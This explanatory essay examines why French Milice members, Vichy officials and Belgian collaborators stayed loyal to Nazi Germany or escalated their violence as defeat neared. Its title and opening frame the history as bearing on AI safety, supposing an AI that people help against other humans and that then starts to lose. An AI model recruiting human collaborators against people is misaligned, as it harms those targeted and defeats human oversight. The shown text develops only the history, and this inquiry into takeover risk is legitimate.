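# Collaborators with Nazi Germany who stayed loyal to the end: why they became more violent instead of changing sides, and what this suggests about people who have helped an AI

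## Who the committed collaborators were and what choices they had

Germany defeated France in June 1940 and occupied part or all of the country until 1944. Many French people worked with the occupiers, among them ministers, policemen, journalists, builders and soldiers. Most of them drifted away, hid or changed sides as Germany's defeat came closer. A small minority instead fought the Resistance more savagely in 1944 than before and followed the retreating Germans across the Rhine. A few hundred of them were still fighting in Berlin in the last days of the war. Belgium and other occupied countries had similar minorities. Their conduct also bears on the AI safety question of what people who had knowingly helped an AI against other humans would do once the AI began to lose.

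### Occupied France and the Vichy government

Under the armistice of 22 June 1940, German troops occupied three-fifths of France, including Paris, the Channel and Atlantic coasts and the main economic centres. The south stayed unoccupied until November 1942. On 10 July 1940 the French parliament voted full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain, the hero of Verdun in the First World War. His government settled in the town of Vichy and abolished parliamentary democracy. Its "National Revolution", which the Germans had not imposed, purged communists, Freemasons and Jews from public life.

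Vichy wanted collaboration more than Hitler did. *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944* (Lemmes, 2008) lists three things Vichy could offer: the defence of its empire against the Allies, the economic resources of the unoccupied zone, and Pétain's authority over officials and the public. In return, Vichy hoped to become a junior partner in a German-run Europe, which Hitler never intended to allow. In November 1942 the Allies landed in Morocco and Algeria, the German army overran the southern zone, and the French navy scuttled its fleet at Toulon. Vichy had very little left to bargain with, but it kept collaborating. By then, Lemmes argues, the regime could survive only if Germany won or at least negotiated a peace.

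### State collaboration and collaborationism

In 1968 the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann distinguished state collaboration from collaborationism, and historians of wartime France still use the distinction. According to the summary in EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, state collaboration rests on necessity, can be voluntary or involuntary, and aims to keep public order and the economy going. Collaborationism is intentional, individual and based on conviction, so a collaborationist is someone who worked with the Germans out of political sympathy. A builder who poured concrete for the German coastal defences because the Germans paid well was a collaborator but not a collaborationist.

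The line between Pétain's circle and the collaborationists in Paris is blurry. Both were anticommunist and antisemitic, and the Paris men were motivated by ambition as well as belief. Many of the most extreme thought of themselves as patriots. Lemmes follows the historian Philippe Burrin in treating the difference as one of degree, and he dates their real split to November 1942. Vichy then became less zealous and gave up any idea of joining the war on Germany's side. Just as the war was turning against Germany, the Paris collaborationists threw themselves into collaboration without limits, which Lemmes calls "a kind of a forward flight".

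The German ambassador, Otto Abetz, had encouraged and funded a whole landscape of rival parties in Paris, partly to put pressure on Vichy. These are the organisations that matter most for what came later:

- The Milice was a paramilitary force that Pierre Laval, Vichy's head of government, set up in January 1943 to fight the Resistance; Joseph Darnand, a far-right veteran who later ran all of Vichy's police, led it in practice.
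- The Parti populaire français (PPF) was the party of Jacques Doriot, a former communist turned fierce anticommunist, and dated from the 1930s.
- The Rassemblement national populaire (RNP) was the party that Marcel Déat, a former socialist, co-founded in Paris in 1941.
- The Légion des volontaires français (LVF) sent Frenchmen to fight the Soviet Union on the Eastern Front; 13,400 volunteered and 5,800 got in, the rest failing on health or police record.
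- The Waffen-SS, the fighting arm of the SS, opened a French unit in July 1943 and recruited some 3,000 Frenchmen by the summer of 1944.
- The Rexists were Léon Degrelle's movement in French-speaking Belgium, which also sent volunteers to the Eastern Front.

### How many there were, and who stayed

Lemmes puts the membership of the collaborationist groups at perhaps 150,000 at their peak in 1942. Adding late joiners and the Milice, he estimates that 250,000 French people were collaborationists at some point in the war, or roughly six in a thousand in a country of about 40 million. Burrin estimates that there were one to two million sympathisers, but he bases this on sales of collaborationist weeklies, and buying a newspaper took little commitment.

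Collaborationism was at first mostly a middle- and upper-class movement, and only a minority of party members had been politically active before the war. In 1943 and 1944 the middle and upper classes largely withdrew. Young working-class men, often with unstable jobs or a criminal record, made up a growing share of those who remained, and they filled the new armed formations. The Milice had about 25,000 members in 1943, fewer than its founders had hoped. Its leaders came almost entirely from the pre-war extreme right. Below them were devoted followers of Pétain who had joined its predecessor, the Service d'ordre légionnaire, in 1941 and 1942, followed by young men who wanted a job, enjoyed having authority, or hoped to escape compulsory labour in Germany.

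Many of the people who carried weapons for Germany were therefore not collaborationists in Hoffmann's sense. In autumn 1941 the German military administration judged that only 30 to 40 per cent of the LVF's volunteers were "idealists", and considered the rest unemployed men and adventurers. Any claim that people fought to the end because of their beliefs has to account for this estimate, although it covers the men who signed up in 1941, not those still serving three years later.

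The committed core is the group of collaborators still actively serving the German side after the summer of 1944, whatever their reasons. Most of the collaborationists of 1942 were never part of this group, and some of the men in it had little interest in politics.

### What the war looked like from their side

Most of the dates below come from the chronology that Gordon (1998), in *Historical Dictionary of World War II France*, provides.

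| Date | The war | The collaborators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 1943 | German forces surrender at Stalingrad | Vichy has created the Milice three days earlier |
| July 1943 | Allies land in Sicily (10 July); Mussolini falls from power | The Waffen-SS creates a French unit (22 July) |
| 6 October 1943 | Allied and Free French forces liberate Corsica | |
| January 1944 | Soviet armies push west; the Allies fight their way up Italy | Darnand takes charge of all Vichy's security forces |
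| 6 June 1944 | Allies land in Normandy | |
| 15 August 1944 | Allies land in Provence | |
| 25 August 1944 | German forces in Paris surrender | The Germans have moved Pétain and Laval to Belfort, near the German border, on 20 August |
| 8 September 1944 | | Pétain arrives at Sigmaringen in southern Germany |
| 23 November 1944 | The Allies liberate Strasbourg | French SS men, members of the Milice and others form the SS division Charlemagne in late 1944 |
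| April 1945 | Allied troops take Sigmaringen; Soviet armies surround Berlin | Some French SS men fight in Berlin |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany surrenders | |

The Milice and the French unit of the Waffen-SS were both founded after the Allied landings in North Africa, so nobody joined them in 1940, when German victory looked final, and then found himself stuck. Some members had already committed themselves to the Service d'ordre légionnaire or the collaborationist parties in Paris, but they chose to join these two bodies when the war was already going badly for Germany.

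The table records the course of the war, but a member of the Milice may have judged Germany's chances quite differently, at least until the summer of 1944. Gordon describes the remaining supporters of Vichy and collaboration as people who discounted naval and air power, saw the war as a land conflict, and expected a stalemate favourable to Germany. In early 1943 some still imagined winning back a French empire inside a German-led Europe.

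### The five choices

A collaborator in 1944 could carry on, escalate, resign or hide, flee with the Germans, or defect. Some of the confusion about the committed core comes from failing to distinguish these choices.

Carrying on means doing the same work for the same side as before. Vichy's office for Jewish affairs, which prepared and administered the regime's anti-Jewish laws, kept to a policy of "business as usual" even after the Allies had landed in Normandy, according to Gordon's dictionary. Trains were still leaving the Drancy camp near Paris for the extermination camps in mid-August 1944. An official who kept processing files that summer was helping to persecute people in the regime's last weeks, yet he need not have changed his behaviour at all. Habit and obedience could explain why he carried on, but they explain much less well why someone would take up a new and more violent role.

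Escalating means moving to graver acts or closer ties with the Germans, and radicalising means escalating while Germany's chances are falling. In late 1943 the Germans began to arm the militias of the collaborationist parties and use them as police auxiliaries. A party member who handed out leaflets in 1941 and went on armed raids in 1944 had radicalised, but a nineteen-year-old who joined the Milice in 1944 to avoid labour service and went on the same raids had not, because he was violent from the start. An organisation can therefore become more brutal without any member radicalising, if milder people leave and rougher ones replace them. We cannot tell this turnover apart from radicalisation using figures for Milice killings alone.

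Collaborators who resigned or hid stopped serving Germany but did nothing for the Allies. Charles Mercier du Paty de Clam, a civil servant who had taken over the office for Jewish affairs, left in May 1944 as defeat approached. Laval replaced him with Joseph Antignac, one of the office's senior officials, and the work continued. His departure deprived Germany of one administrator without helping the Allies, so counting such departures as changes of side would make defection look much more common than it was. The same problem arises on a larger scale with Vichy's youth organisations. According to Gordon's dictionary, they had either gone over to the Resistance or dissolved into apathy by the liberation, and a membership roll would not show which had happened.

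Going to Germany did not by itself make a French collaborator part of the committed core. Many collaborationists went of their own accord, but Pétain and Laval were there because the Germans had moved them. Even among those who chose to go, some wanted only to escape French courts and Resistance firing squads. Whether someone belonged to the core depends on what they did for Germany after arriving.

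Defecting means changing sides and helping the opponent. Admiral François Darlan, the most famous defector from Vichy, had led its government until April 1942 and had met Hitler to seek closer collaboration. He was in Algiers when the Allies landed on 8 November 1942, and he went over to them on 14 November. An assassin shot him on Christmas Eve. Darlan counts as a defector because he helped the Allies, but their troops were already ashore around him, so his defection was partly a surrender. He also had forces and a colonial administration to bring with him. The leader of a Milice squad in a provincial town in 1944 had nothing comparable to offer, and people in that town would probably have recognised him. Darlan's case shows that a senior man could change sides in 1942, but it is poor evidence that a junior one with a violent record could do so two years later.

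### The question and the candidate answers

Germany's chance of winning fell almost without interruption between early 1943 and the spring of 1945. Most collaborators responded by doing less for Germany, but a few did as much as before or more. The reason these few stayed may not explain why they did so much. Someone who saw no safe way out had a reason to stay, but he could have stayed and done as little as possible, so that reason alone doesn't explain why some went on to torture prisoners or volunteer for the SS.

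Historians and social scientists have several candidates:

- Burned bridges: some had done things so grave or so public that changing sides would no longer have made them safe.
- Fear of punishment: leaving early bought little if the leniency gap was small, meaning that courts and mobs would treat someone who changed sides now hardly better than someone still serving at the defeat.
- Conviction: the people who stayed believed in the cause, or hated communism enough to prefer going down with Germany.
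- Reprisals: Resistance attacks on collaborators and their families provoked them into killing in return.
- Comrades: men fought on for the small group around them, which by then was often the only one that would have them.
- Compulsion: German authorities or French commanders left them no real alternative.
- Selection: the less committed left first, so that those who remained were unlike those who had joined.

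Chance is the least satisfying explanation and the hardest to rule out. Louis Malle's 1974 film *Lacombe, Lucien* follows a peasant boy who joins the Gestapo's French helpers more or less by accident. The historian Paul Jankowski compares him with the characters of several French novelists, "creatures of circumstance and happenstance" who have little to say about class, nation or ideology. Novels and films are not evidence of how often this happened. But if a fair number of real recruits joined the way Lucien did, then chance is part of why some men stayed and others went home, and no theory of motives can fully explain the difference.

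## The Milice in 1944

### Joseph Darnand's path to the SS

Joseph Darnand, who led the Milice in practice, had fought Germany in two wars. He enlisted in January 1916, at eighteen. In July 1918 he crossed the German lines in Champagne with a small party and brought back prisoners and news of a coming offensive. The raid made him a war hero. After the war he ran a transport company in Nice and joined several far-right organisations, including the Cagoule, a secret society that planted bombs, murdered opponents and hid weapons across France. In 1939 and 1940 he led commando raids against the Germans and won more decorations. The Germans captured him in June 1940, but he escaped and returned to Nice.

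Darnand had a reputation for disliking Germans. In March 1942 an informant told American intelligence officers that he would make a "damned good fighter" if he could be with the Allies, though he probably wouldn't fall for de Gaulle, according to wartime index cards later declassified by the CIA. This judgement was already out of date. By the spring of 1941 Darnand was telling a friend that France had been wrong to go to war in 1939, and the German attack on the Soviet Union that June moved him further from the Allies. He came back from a visit to the Eastern Front in July 1942 convinced that France had to fight communism, according to *Le Service d'ordre légionnaire et la Milice de Toulouse-Pyrénées* (Berrardelli, 2024), a master's thesis based on post-war court files from nine departments in the south-west.

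His turn towards Germany therefore began while Germany was winning. He was slower to commit to the SS. When Vichy first discussed sending a thousand miliciens (members of the Milice) into a French SS unit, Darnand refused to send them if the unit would have to fight other Frenchmen. Meanwhile Resistance gunmen had begun to shoot miliciens, and neither Vichy nor the German army would give the Milice weapons, but the SS would. In August 1943 (accounts differ on whether it was the 8th or the 18th), within weeks of Mussolini's fall, Darnand joined the Waffen-SS and swore personal loyalty to Hitler. Berrardelli describes a bargain in which Darnand promised 400 Milice cadres for the French SS unit and the SS promised arms for the Milice. Between 200 and 300 men had followed him by October.

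Judging by the bargain, he seems to have sworn the oath more because he needed guns than out of conviction, and he reportedly even approached the Free French in 1943. The Germans did not give him everything he wanted. In September 1943 he, Marcel Déat and others signed a plan for a new government that would include all the collaborationist leaders, but the German government refused to acknowledge it. An American card from March 1944 records that he was still pressing the Germans for better weapons, "with some success".

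Whatever his mix of motives, Darnand radicalised in the strict sense, because he tied himself more closely to Germany as its chances fell. On 8 October 1943 Paris radio announced that he and fourteen senior Milice officers had enlisted in the SS. After that he could hardly present himself as a servant of Vichy who dealt with the Germans out of necessity.

### How many belonged, and why they joined

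Most estimates of the Milice's membership in 1944 fall between 25,000 and 30,000, though some exceed 35,000. *La milice* (Azéma, 1990), a study based entirely on archives, gives a maximum of 30,000 and describes the members as often from modest backgrounds. Most of them gave the organisation a few hours a week. The Franc-Garde, the full-time branch whose members were armed and lived in barracks, was much smaller, and one estimate puts the Milice's armed men at little more than 8,000.

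Even the part-time figure probably overstates the Milice's strength. Berrardelli found that when the Milice replaced the Service d'ordre légionnaire (SOL) in January 1943, its clerks carried over every SOL member who had not resigned in writing. Sometimes they crossed out "S.O.L." on the old membership form and wrote "Milice" instead. Three-quarters of the members did not turn up to the weekly meetings. A Milice secretary in the department of Tarn-et-Garonne later testified that when he asked former SOL men to come in, sign their papers and supply a photograph, nine out of ten never answered. The total membership is therefore a poor guide to how many people did the things for which the Milice became notorious.

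People who joined after the changeover had at least chosen to. Berrardelli traced 1,560 of them in the south-west and found a stated motive for 626. Self-interest accounted for 39 per cent, the influence of relatives, friends or superiors for 30 per cent, and political ideals for only 23 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the SOL.

The most common motive, given by 194 people, was to avoid compulsory labour in Germany. In May 1943 Laval had agreed to exempt a quota of young men who signed up for the Franc-Garde. Money was another motive. Georges Dedieu, a factory worker in the Ariège, earned 1,300 francs a month and could not feed his family on it; the Franc-Garde offered him 2,500. René Mirande, a convicted thief in Toulouse, joined to escape another prison term and stayed nine months for the free meals. Paul Jankowski wrote in 1991 that petty criminals across France joined because recruiters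 promised to commute their sentences. Regular rations were a strong attraction when civilians were close to starving. Some recruits wanted revenge because Allied bombs had killed or injured members of their families, or because the Resistance had threatened, extorted or attacked them.

Recruits who had joined the Milice to avoid forced labour in Germany could still be sent there if they refused to carry a rifle and live in barracks. The Milice put forward 180 young men from the region for the Franc-Garde at Vichy, and Berrardelli found the files of 72. Of these, 33 went to Vichy, but 14 ended up working in Germany because Milice chiefs sent away those who refused to go to Vichy, along with others they thought lukewarm or unreliable.

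Families often joined together. Berrardelli counted 653 miliciens from 265 families, and one chief in Tarn-et-Garonne enrolled six of his relatives, including a son of fourteen. He may have been motivated by money as well as enthusiasm, since the monthly allowance of each departmental branch rose with its membership.

These statements about motive come largely from people under investigation for collaboration, who had good reason to say they joined out of hunger rather than belief, so the true share of believers was probably above 23 per cent. The SOL men faced the same courts, and two-thirds of them admitted to ideals, but many of those could say they had hoped to fight the Germans one day, which was safe to say in 1945. In 1941 the German army judged 30 to 40 per cent of the LVF volunteers to be "idealists", and that range may be closer to the true share for the Milice as well.

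### The people who left

Berrardelli counted 766 resignations from the Milice in the nine departments between March 1943 and August 1944. The region's total membership was between 3,000 and 3,500.

| Period | Resignations | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February to August 1943 | 249 | Former SOL men object to the new policing role |
| September to December 1943 | 210 | Darnand joins the SS; forged death threats arrive |
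| January to April 1944 | 93 | The Milice sends men to fight the Resistance in the Alps |
| May to July 1944 | 166 | The Milice calls up its part-time members |

Resignations peaked in September 1943, at 112. Berrardelli attributes many of the autumn departures to Darnand's oath, and four of the nine departmental chiefs did leave at about this time and were replaced by men keener on collaboration. But the radio did not announce the oath until October, and the September resignations may have had another cause. Pierre Lacomme, the new regional chief in Toulouse, wanted to keep only convinced members. That September, more than 200 people in the department of Haute-Garonne, most of them miliciens, received letters that appeared to come from communist resisters and threatened them with death unless they resigned by 1 October.

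The Milice had almost certainly written the letters. A Milice typist confirmed it to police intelligence, the style matched official Milice documents, and the deputy head of the local Milice's intelligence service told a friend the same. At least 150 people probably resigned as a result. In mid-October the Milice sent another 200 letters, this time to the people who had resigned, calling them cowards.

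The half-hearted usually drift away from an organisation and leave the committed behind without anyone planning it, but in Toulouse the chief seems to have arranged this. The same thing may have been happening higher up. American radio monitors noted on 10 March 1944 that Darnand had ordered the arrest of seven important Milice leaders, although they recorded no reason.

### Police powers, courts martial and the move north

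On 1 January 1944 Darnand became Vichy's secretary-general for the maintenance of order. *Selbstschutzpolizei*, a page on the French government's remembrance site Chemins de mémoire, attributes the promotion to the Germans, who expected an Allied landing and had lost confidence in Pétain. The post put him in charge of the national police, the gendarmerie, the mobile reserve units, the Paris police, the transport police, the fire services and the prisons. He then placed miliciens in key posts. Lacomme, the chief who had wanted only convinced men in Toulouse, went to run the prisons of the Lyon region. Joseph Schivo, a former departmental chief of the Milice, took over the prison at Eysses in the south-west after 54 detainees escaped.

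Within three weeks, on 20 January, a law allowed Darnand to set up courts martial for people caught in armed attacks on the state. He appointed the three judges, defendants had no lawyer and no right of appeal, and a firing squad carried out death sentences at once. *La Milice et les cours martiales* (Douzou and Sansico, 2001) examines the court martial in Lyon, which sat from 2 February to 4 August 1944. Darnand took a personal interest in these trials. In late February, American monitors noted that he had gone to Villeneuve to attend the trial of twelve communists, who had since been executed by firing squad. *La milice française* (Cointet, 2013) dates the Milice's transformation into a fascist force to about this time, a year after its foundation, and treats the courts martial as the form its political violence now took.

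Mobile reserve policemen and gendarmes also did some of this killing. According to the French history site Pôle Jean Moulin, they served in the courts' firing squads from February 1944, while some of their colleagues deserted to the groups they were supposed to be hunting. A policeman who had joined the force in peacetime could end up shooting resisters on the orders of a Milice court without ever having joined a collaborationist organization.

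The Milice also spread into the northern half of France. Vichy had created it for the south, and it had not previously been allowed to compete with the rival Paris parties in the north. Berrardelli dates the German permission to January 1944; Audiat, in *Waffen SS et Milice*, puts it in February and describes Parisians who had barely heard of the miliciens watching a new set of occupiers move in. Audiat also writes that the Milice automatically enrolled every member of the collaborationist parties who was old enough to carry arms. This may have been roughly true in parts of the north. Around Bordeaux, where the Milice only became active in April, it absorbed the local RNP, the LVF's civilian branch and a pro-German youth movement. But in the south-west, the regional heads of the PPF and the RNP refused to hand their members over, and Berrardelli found no RNP member there who had joined the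 Milice.

### From Glières to the June mobilisation

The Milice's biggest military operation was its failed attempt to clear the plateau of Glières, in the Alps of Haute-Savoie. By the end of January 1944 about 400 resisters had dug in there, expecting Allied planes to drop weapons. The Germans demanded that Vichy clear the plateau quickly. The Milice sent its Franc-Garde, asked the other departments for volunteers, and picked men itself where too few came forward. When its attack in March failed, it called in German troops to take the plateau. Between January and April, 93 men from the south-west resigned, most of them because they would not fight other Frenchmen. Their chiefs refused dozens of other resignations, including that of André Pourque, who joined the Resistance soon afterwards.

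On 7 June, the day after the Normandy landings, the Milice called up the part-time volunteers of the Franc-Garde, who numbered about 10,400 on paper. Only about a third seem to have reported. The Milice planned to use them to hold down the interior of France, not to fight the Allied armies. On 14 June, Darnand, a sworn SS officer, joined Vichy's cabinet as secretary of state for the interior, in charge of all internal order.

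By Berrardelli's count, at least 630 miliciens in the south-west answered the call-up, about one member in five, and another 310 resigned, tried to resign or refused to come. In the Lot the prefect requisitioned eleven miliciens to replace policemen who had gone over to the Resistance, and two reported for duty.

Some of the 630 had little choice. Roger Laffont, a 36-year-old butcher in Tarn-et-Garonne, had mostly attended meetings about social questions. When the Milice offered him a weapon in April, he sent in his resignation but got no reply. He then refused the mobilisation order three times. On 14 July miliciens took him by force, and when he still refused, their chief, Gabriel Dumontier, imprisoned him. Dumontier had become chief shortly after the landings because the department was mobilising so poorly, and he locked up about ten of his own members for refusing to carry arms.

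Meanwhile, boys were joining the fighting. Members of the Milice's youth movement, whose average age was seventeen, had until then handed out leaflets and sold the newspaper. At the end of June the Milice opened a school at Pamiers that trained about 90 pupils, some as young as eleven, before 15 August. Graduates went to Franc-Garde units fighting the Resistance.

### The killings

The best-known murders fall into two groups, separated by the death of Philippe Henriot, Vichy's information minister and its most effective radio propagandist.

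The Milice had started killing before then. Cointet lists Maurice Sarraut, a Toulouse newspaper owner shot dead in December 1943, among its victims. On 9 January 1944, eight days after Darnand took over the police, the Milice killed Victor Basch and his wife, both about 80, at Neyron near Lyon. The Gestapo and the Milice had both been hunting Basch, a professor of Jewish origin and president of the League of Human Rights, according to Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Victor Basch* (2013). He died more than five months before Henriot, although popular accounts sometimes include him among the people the Milice killed to avenge Henriot.

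The same correction applies to Jean Zay, a former education minister whom Vichy had held in prison since 1940. On 20 June miliciens took him from his prison at Riom, pretending to transfer him, and shot him in a wood. Delperrié de Bayac (1994), in *Histoire de la milice*, names Zay, Henriot and the politician Georges Mandel in a single chapter title. All three died within three weeks, but Zay was killed before the other two.

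Resisters disguised as miliciens shot Henriot in his apartment at the ministry before dawn on 28 June but spared his wife, who was in the room. The next day, at Rillieux-la-Pape outside Lyon, the local Milice chief Paul Touvier had seven Jewish prisoners shot in reprisal. On 7 July miliciens killed Mandel, a conservative former minister and a Jew. Touvier spent decades in hiding, often with the help of Catholic clergy. JTA's *Cabinet Member Denounces Attempt to Vindicate French Collaborators* reported that the Paris Court of Appeals had dismissed all charges against him. In 1994 another court convicted him of ordering the Rillieux shootings.

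A week later, on 14 July, inmates of the Santé prison in Paris rebelled, and the Franc-Garde killed 34 of them while putting down the revolt. These killings were not directly connected to Henriot. The Milice also killed six men without a trial outside Rennes, in Brittany, that month, according to a memorial booklet from Pôle Jean Moulin. Both places were in the northern zone, where the Milice had been active for only a few months.

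The murders of famous people were a small part of what the Milice did. In the Ariège, 78 of the 86 executions during the occupation took place in its last months, though this counts victims of the Germans as well as of the French. On 10 June miliciens and PPF members joined German troops of the SS division Das Reich in an attack on a band of resisters near Betchat. The resisters escaped, but 42 men, women and children from nearby villages were killed. On 6 July about 120 miliciens, with mobile reserve police, attacked 70 young resisters at Roquefixade, killed 16 of them and lost two of their own.

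The Milice's intelligence branch, the "second service", carried out most of the torture. At the château de Ferron in Lot-et-Garonne its men held about fifty prisoners, beat them with clubs and whips, and used a medical machine to give electric shocks to prisoners in a bathtub. Jacques Villate, the doctor assigned to the Franc-Garde there, described finding a naked man in the bath with his hands tied behind him and his back covered in bruises. The head of the local second service threatened Villate for objecting too loudly. In the Ariège a 61-year-old priest, Raphaël Baurès, questioned prisoners and offered some of them the chance to join the Milice instead of facing torture.

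The Milice also helped the Germans find people to deport. In the Ariège it handed over 42 of the 106 people whom the Germans deported in 1944. In Tarn-et-Garonne a retired 67-year-old milicien gave his chief a list of the department's Jews. The chief passed it on, and German police arrested more than thirty people between March and June.

Much of this violence involved money. Miliciens who raided a garage in Haute-Garonne took more than 500,000 francs' worth of goods, including wheat, bicycles and radios. On 23 July Paul Pacaud, a departmental secretary of the Milice, arrested Jean Silberstein and threatened to have him deported to Germany unless he paid 100,000 francs. Silberstein handed over the 5,000 he had on him, which Pacaud recorded as a gift to the Milice's charities.

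Assigning blame requires some caution. Berrardelli notes that after the war the press constantly confused the Milice with other French bodies that worked for the Germans, and that many miliciens belonged to several at once. The notorious killings around Saint-Amand-Montrond that summer involved both German police and miliciens. Counts of Milice victims should therefore be treated as approximate, though nothing suggests that the Milice was less violent in 1944 than its reputation.

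### Same men, new men or new powers

The Milice clearly became more radical as an organisation between 1943 and August 1944. It is harder to establish whether its individual members did, because three changes were happening at once.

Some people did worse things than they had before. Darnand is the clearest case. In 1940 he was raiding German lines, in 1943 he would not let his men join a unit that might fight Frenchmen, and by March 1944 he was personally leading miliciens against French resisters. The boys at Pamiers also went from selling newspapers to fighting, though "radicalised" seems an odd word for an eleven-year-old. The court files on ordinary adults are mixed. René Hamelin, an insurance agent in the Hautes-Pyrénées, belonged to Vichy's veterans' legion, then to the SOL and then to the Milice, and took a 3 per cent commission on the sale of confiscated Jewish property. In June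 1944 he became chief accountant to the local Franc-Garde. Laffont the butcher had gone through the same three organisations but ended up in a Milice prison.

Over eighteen months the Milice also lost hundreds of older men with military backgrounds and took in hundreds of young men who wanted a wage or an exemption. Former officers and sergeants made up a quarter of the SOL in the south-west but only 11 per cent of the Milice's new recruits. Keener collaborators replaced the departmental chiefs who left in autumn 1943, and Dumontier got his job in June 1944 because he was willing to coerce people. The new recruits had less to go back to than the old soldiers they replaced, though they were not necessarily more brutal. By 1944 the men choosing whom to promote had themselves survived the earlier purge.

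The Milice also gained new powers. In the spring of 1943, a milicien who hated communists usually had no gun, no authority to arrest anyone and no court that would have people shot on his word. A year later he might have all three. These powers could have produced most of the rise in violence even if nobody had changed his mind. The murder of Sarraut shows that the killing began before Darnand's promotion, but the courts martial, prison governorships and mass arrests came after it.

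New powers probably explain more of the increase than a change of heart among the rank and file. In the south-west, only about a fifth of the members answered the call-up, some of them under duress, and Berrardelli counted 47 inspectors in the second service across nine departments, along with several dozen ordinary agents. Dozens of men with police powers and the freedom to use them as they chose could torture several hundred prisoners without 3,000 radicalised comrades, which they did not have. At least 84 miliciens in the region joined the Resistance between June and August 1944. Selection helps explain why those who had the powers were willing to use them. Counting the torturers of 1944 by the date they joined would do much to separate the two effects.

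Azéma sees less of a break. In his account, the miliciens took the internal logic of the Vichy regime to an extreme, and the Milice fit perfectly into the structures of Pétain's state. This is consistent with careers like Pacaud's. He had been an inspector for Jewish affairs before he worked for the Milice, and in 1944 he had a new employer and wider opportunities but went after much the same people. Azéma's account is less consistent with the men who left, many of whom had been happy to serve Vichy but refused to shoot Frenchmen or take orders from an SS officer.

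### Pétain's rebuke

Pétain had lent the Milice his name and authority from the start. On 6 August 1944, with the Allies breaking out of Normandy, he signed a harsh letter about its "excesses". The Milice had killed Basch, Zay and Mandel between one and seven months earlier, and the court martial in Lyon had held its last session two days before the letter. Pétain seems to have feared that the victors would hold him responsible. Two weeks later, the Germans took him away to Belfort.

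Darnand answered that Pétain had complimented and encouraged him for four years, but now that the Americans were at the gates of Paris, Pétain was telling him he would be a stain on the history of France. He added that Pétain might have made up his mind a little sooner.

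## Whether attacks by the resistance drove the violence

Collaborators explained their violence in 1944 as retaliation for the Resistance's killing of collaborators, and this is partly true. In Belgium the Resistance killed hundreds of them, and two of the worst massacres of that summer began within two days of an attack. If retaliation explained all of the violence, the committed core would have radicalised mainly because of what its enemies did, and its members' beliefs, past crimes and fear of the courts would matter much less.

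### The argument

A reprisal is violence that people commit only because their own side has been attacked. The Milice's assault on Glières was planned repression rather than a reprisal, since it would have gone ahead even if the resisters there had never shot a milicien. Fear of being punished by courts or neighbours after the war is a third motive. A single raid could involve all three.

Killers could also call almost any killing a reprisal. At Rillieux, Paul Touvier had Jewish prisoners killed in reprisal for Philippe Henriot's death, though they had nothing to do with it. In each case, we should therefore ask whether the killers would have struck at that moment without the resistance's attack, and whether they would have chosen the same victims.

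The argument has four steps:

1. The Resistance was killing collaborators.
2. Neither the Germans nor the local authorities protected them.
3. They therefore armed themselves and struck back.
4. Each side's killings led the other side to kill more.

The Milice's first year fits this fairly well. In late November 1943 the underground newspaper *Combat* reported that the Resistance had killed 25 miliciens, about one member in a thousand. By then Darnand had already turned to the SS for guns. Killings like these frighten far more people than they hit, which is why the Milice's forged death threats in Toulouse worked.

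The argument that resistance attacks drove the violence is weaker for the period after the Milice got its guns. Neither Maurice Sarraut nor Victor Basch, two of its first well-known victims, had attacked a milicien.

### Saint-Amand-Montrond

The literary critic Tzvetan Todorov reconstructed the best-known French case in *A French Tragedy*. On 6 June 1944, the day of the Normandy landings, resisters took over Saint-Amand-Montrond, a small town in central France. Publishers Weekly's review of the book attributes the uprising to confusion and misplaced enthusiasm. The fighters discovered the next day that they had moved too early. According to Kirkus Reviews (1996), the Allies were not about to arrive and the local population was unlikely to join in, so the fighters retreated, taking hostages with them.

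The hostages were miliciens and several women, including the wife of Francis Bout de l'An, one of the Milice's most senior men. The Milice seized townspeople in response and threatened to kill them. Local negotiators arranged an exchange that freed the women in late June. Up to this point, each side had taken hostages to get its own people back.

But the resistance band still held the male miliciens while German troops hunted it through the countryside. On 20 July the band hanged thirteen of these hostages. Miliciens and German police then rounded up about 70 Jewish adults and children and threw 36 of them down wells at Guerry, an abandoned farm near Bourges. Menrva Books, summarizing Todorov's study, describes the roundup as retaliation for the hostages' deaths.

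The hangings probably explain why the round-up happened that week, but not why the victims were Jews, who had played no part in the rising and could not have saved the thirteen prisoners. Joseph Lécussan, the Milice chief who organised the round-up on the French side, had led the men who murdered Basch and his wife in January, six months before the hangings, so the miliciens' deaths seem to have prompted the round-up without being his main reason for it.

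Todorov finds similar failures on both sides but still sees "a qualitative difference" between them. This seems right. The Resistance killed prisoners, which is hard to defend, but those prisoners were members of the force it was fighting, whereas the Milice and the Germans killed people for being Jewish.

### Counting the dead in Belgium

Belgium is a better place to test the argument because historians there have counted the killings. *Patronen van Polarisatie* (Vrints 2005) uses doctors' records of causes of death, which mostly exclude people killed by the occupying forces.

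| Year | Homicides in Belgium | Attacks on collaborators |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 109 | Two isolated murders of Rexists |
| 1942 | 216 | 67 fatal attacks, 60 of them in the second half of the year |
| 1943 | Nearly 700 | The violence escalates after Germany introduces compulsory labour |
| 1944 | 1,852 | The killings peak in the summer |

The Partisans, the armed wing of the communist resistance, did most of the killing of collaborators. In February and March 1942 they targeted informers who had endangered resisters. From April they attacked collaborators in general, to frighten others into giving up. They also hoped to set off a spiral of attacks and reprisals that would push ordinary Belgians into active resistance, so collaborators who hit back were doing roughly what the Partisans wanted.

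The historian Albert De Jonghe, cited by Vrints, estimated that the Resistance killed about 850 collaborators during the occupation and that collaborationist militias killed about 150 resisters in revenge. Another 50 to 100 collaborators died in the days of the liberation. The Partisans claimed 1,137 killings between September 1942 and August 1944. By De Jonghe's figures, there were about 1,100 political killings from 1942 to 1944, which leaves some 1,600 homicides unexplained. Armed robbers and people settling private scores probably committed many of these, so the steep rise in the table exaggerates the escalation of political violence.

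Even if De Jonghe's figures are only roughly right, the resistance killed far more collaborators than the militias killed in return. The Germans did much of the killing on the collaborators' behalf. De Wever (1994), in *Greep naar de macht*, counts 305 prisoners whom the Germans executed as hostages between November 1942 and September 1944. Many collaborators retaliated by informing. In January 1943 Hendrik Elias, leader of the Vlaams Nationaal Verbond (VNV), the main party of Flemish nationalist collaborators, told his members to report suspected terrorists to the Germans rather than to the Belgian courts, because he thought the courts would pass the information on to the attackers.

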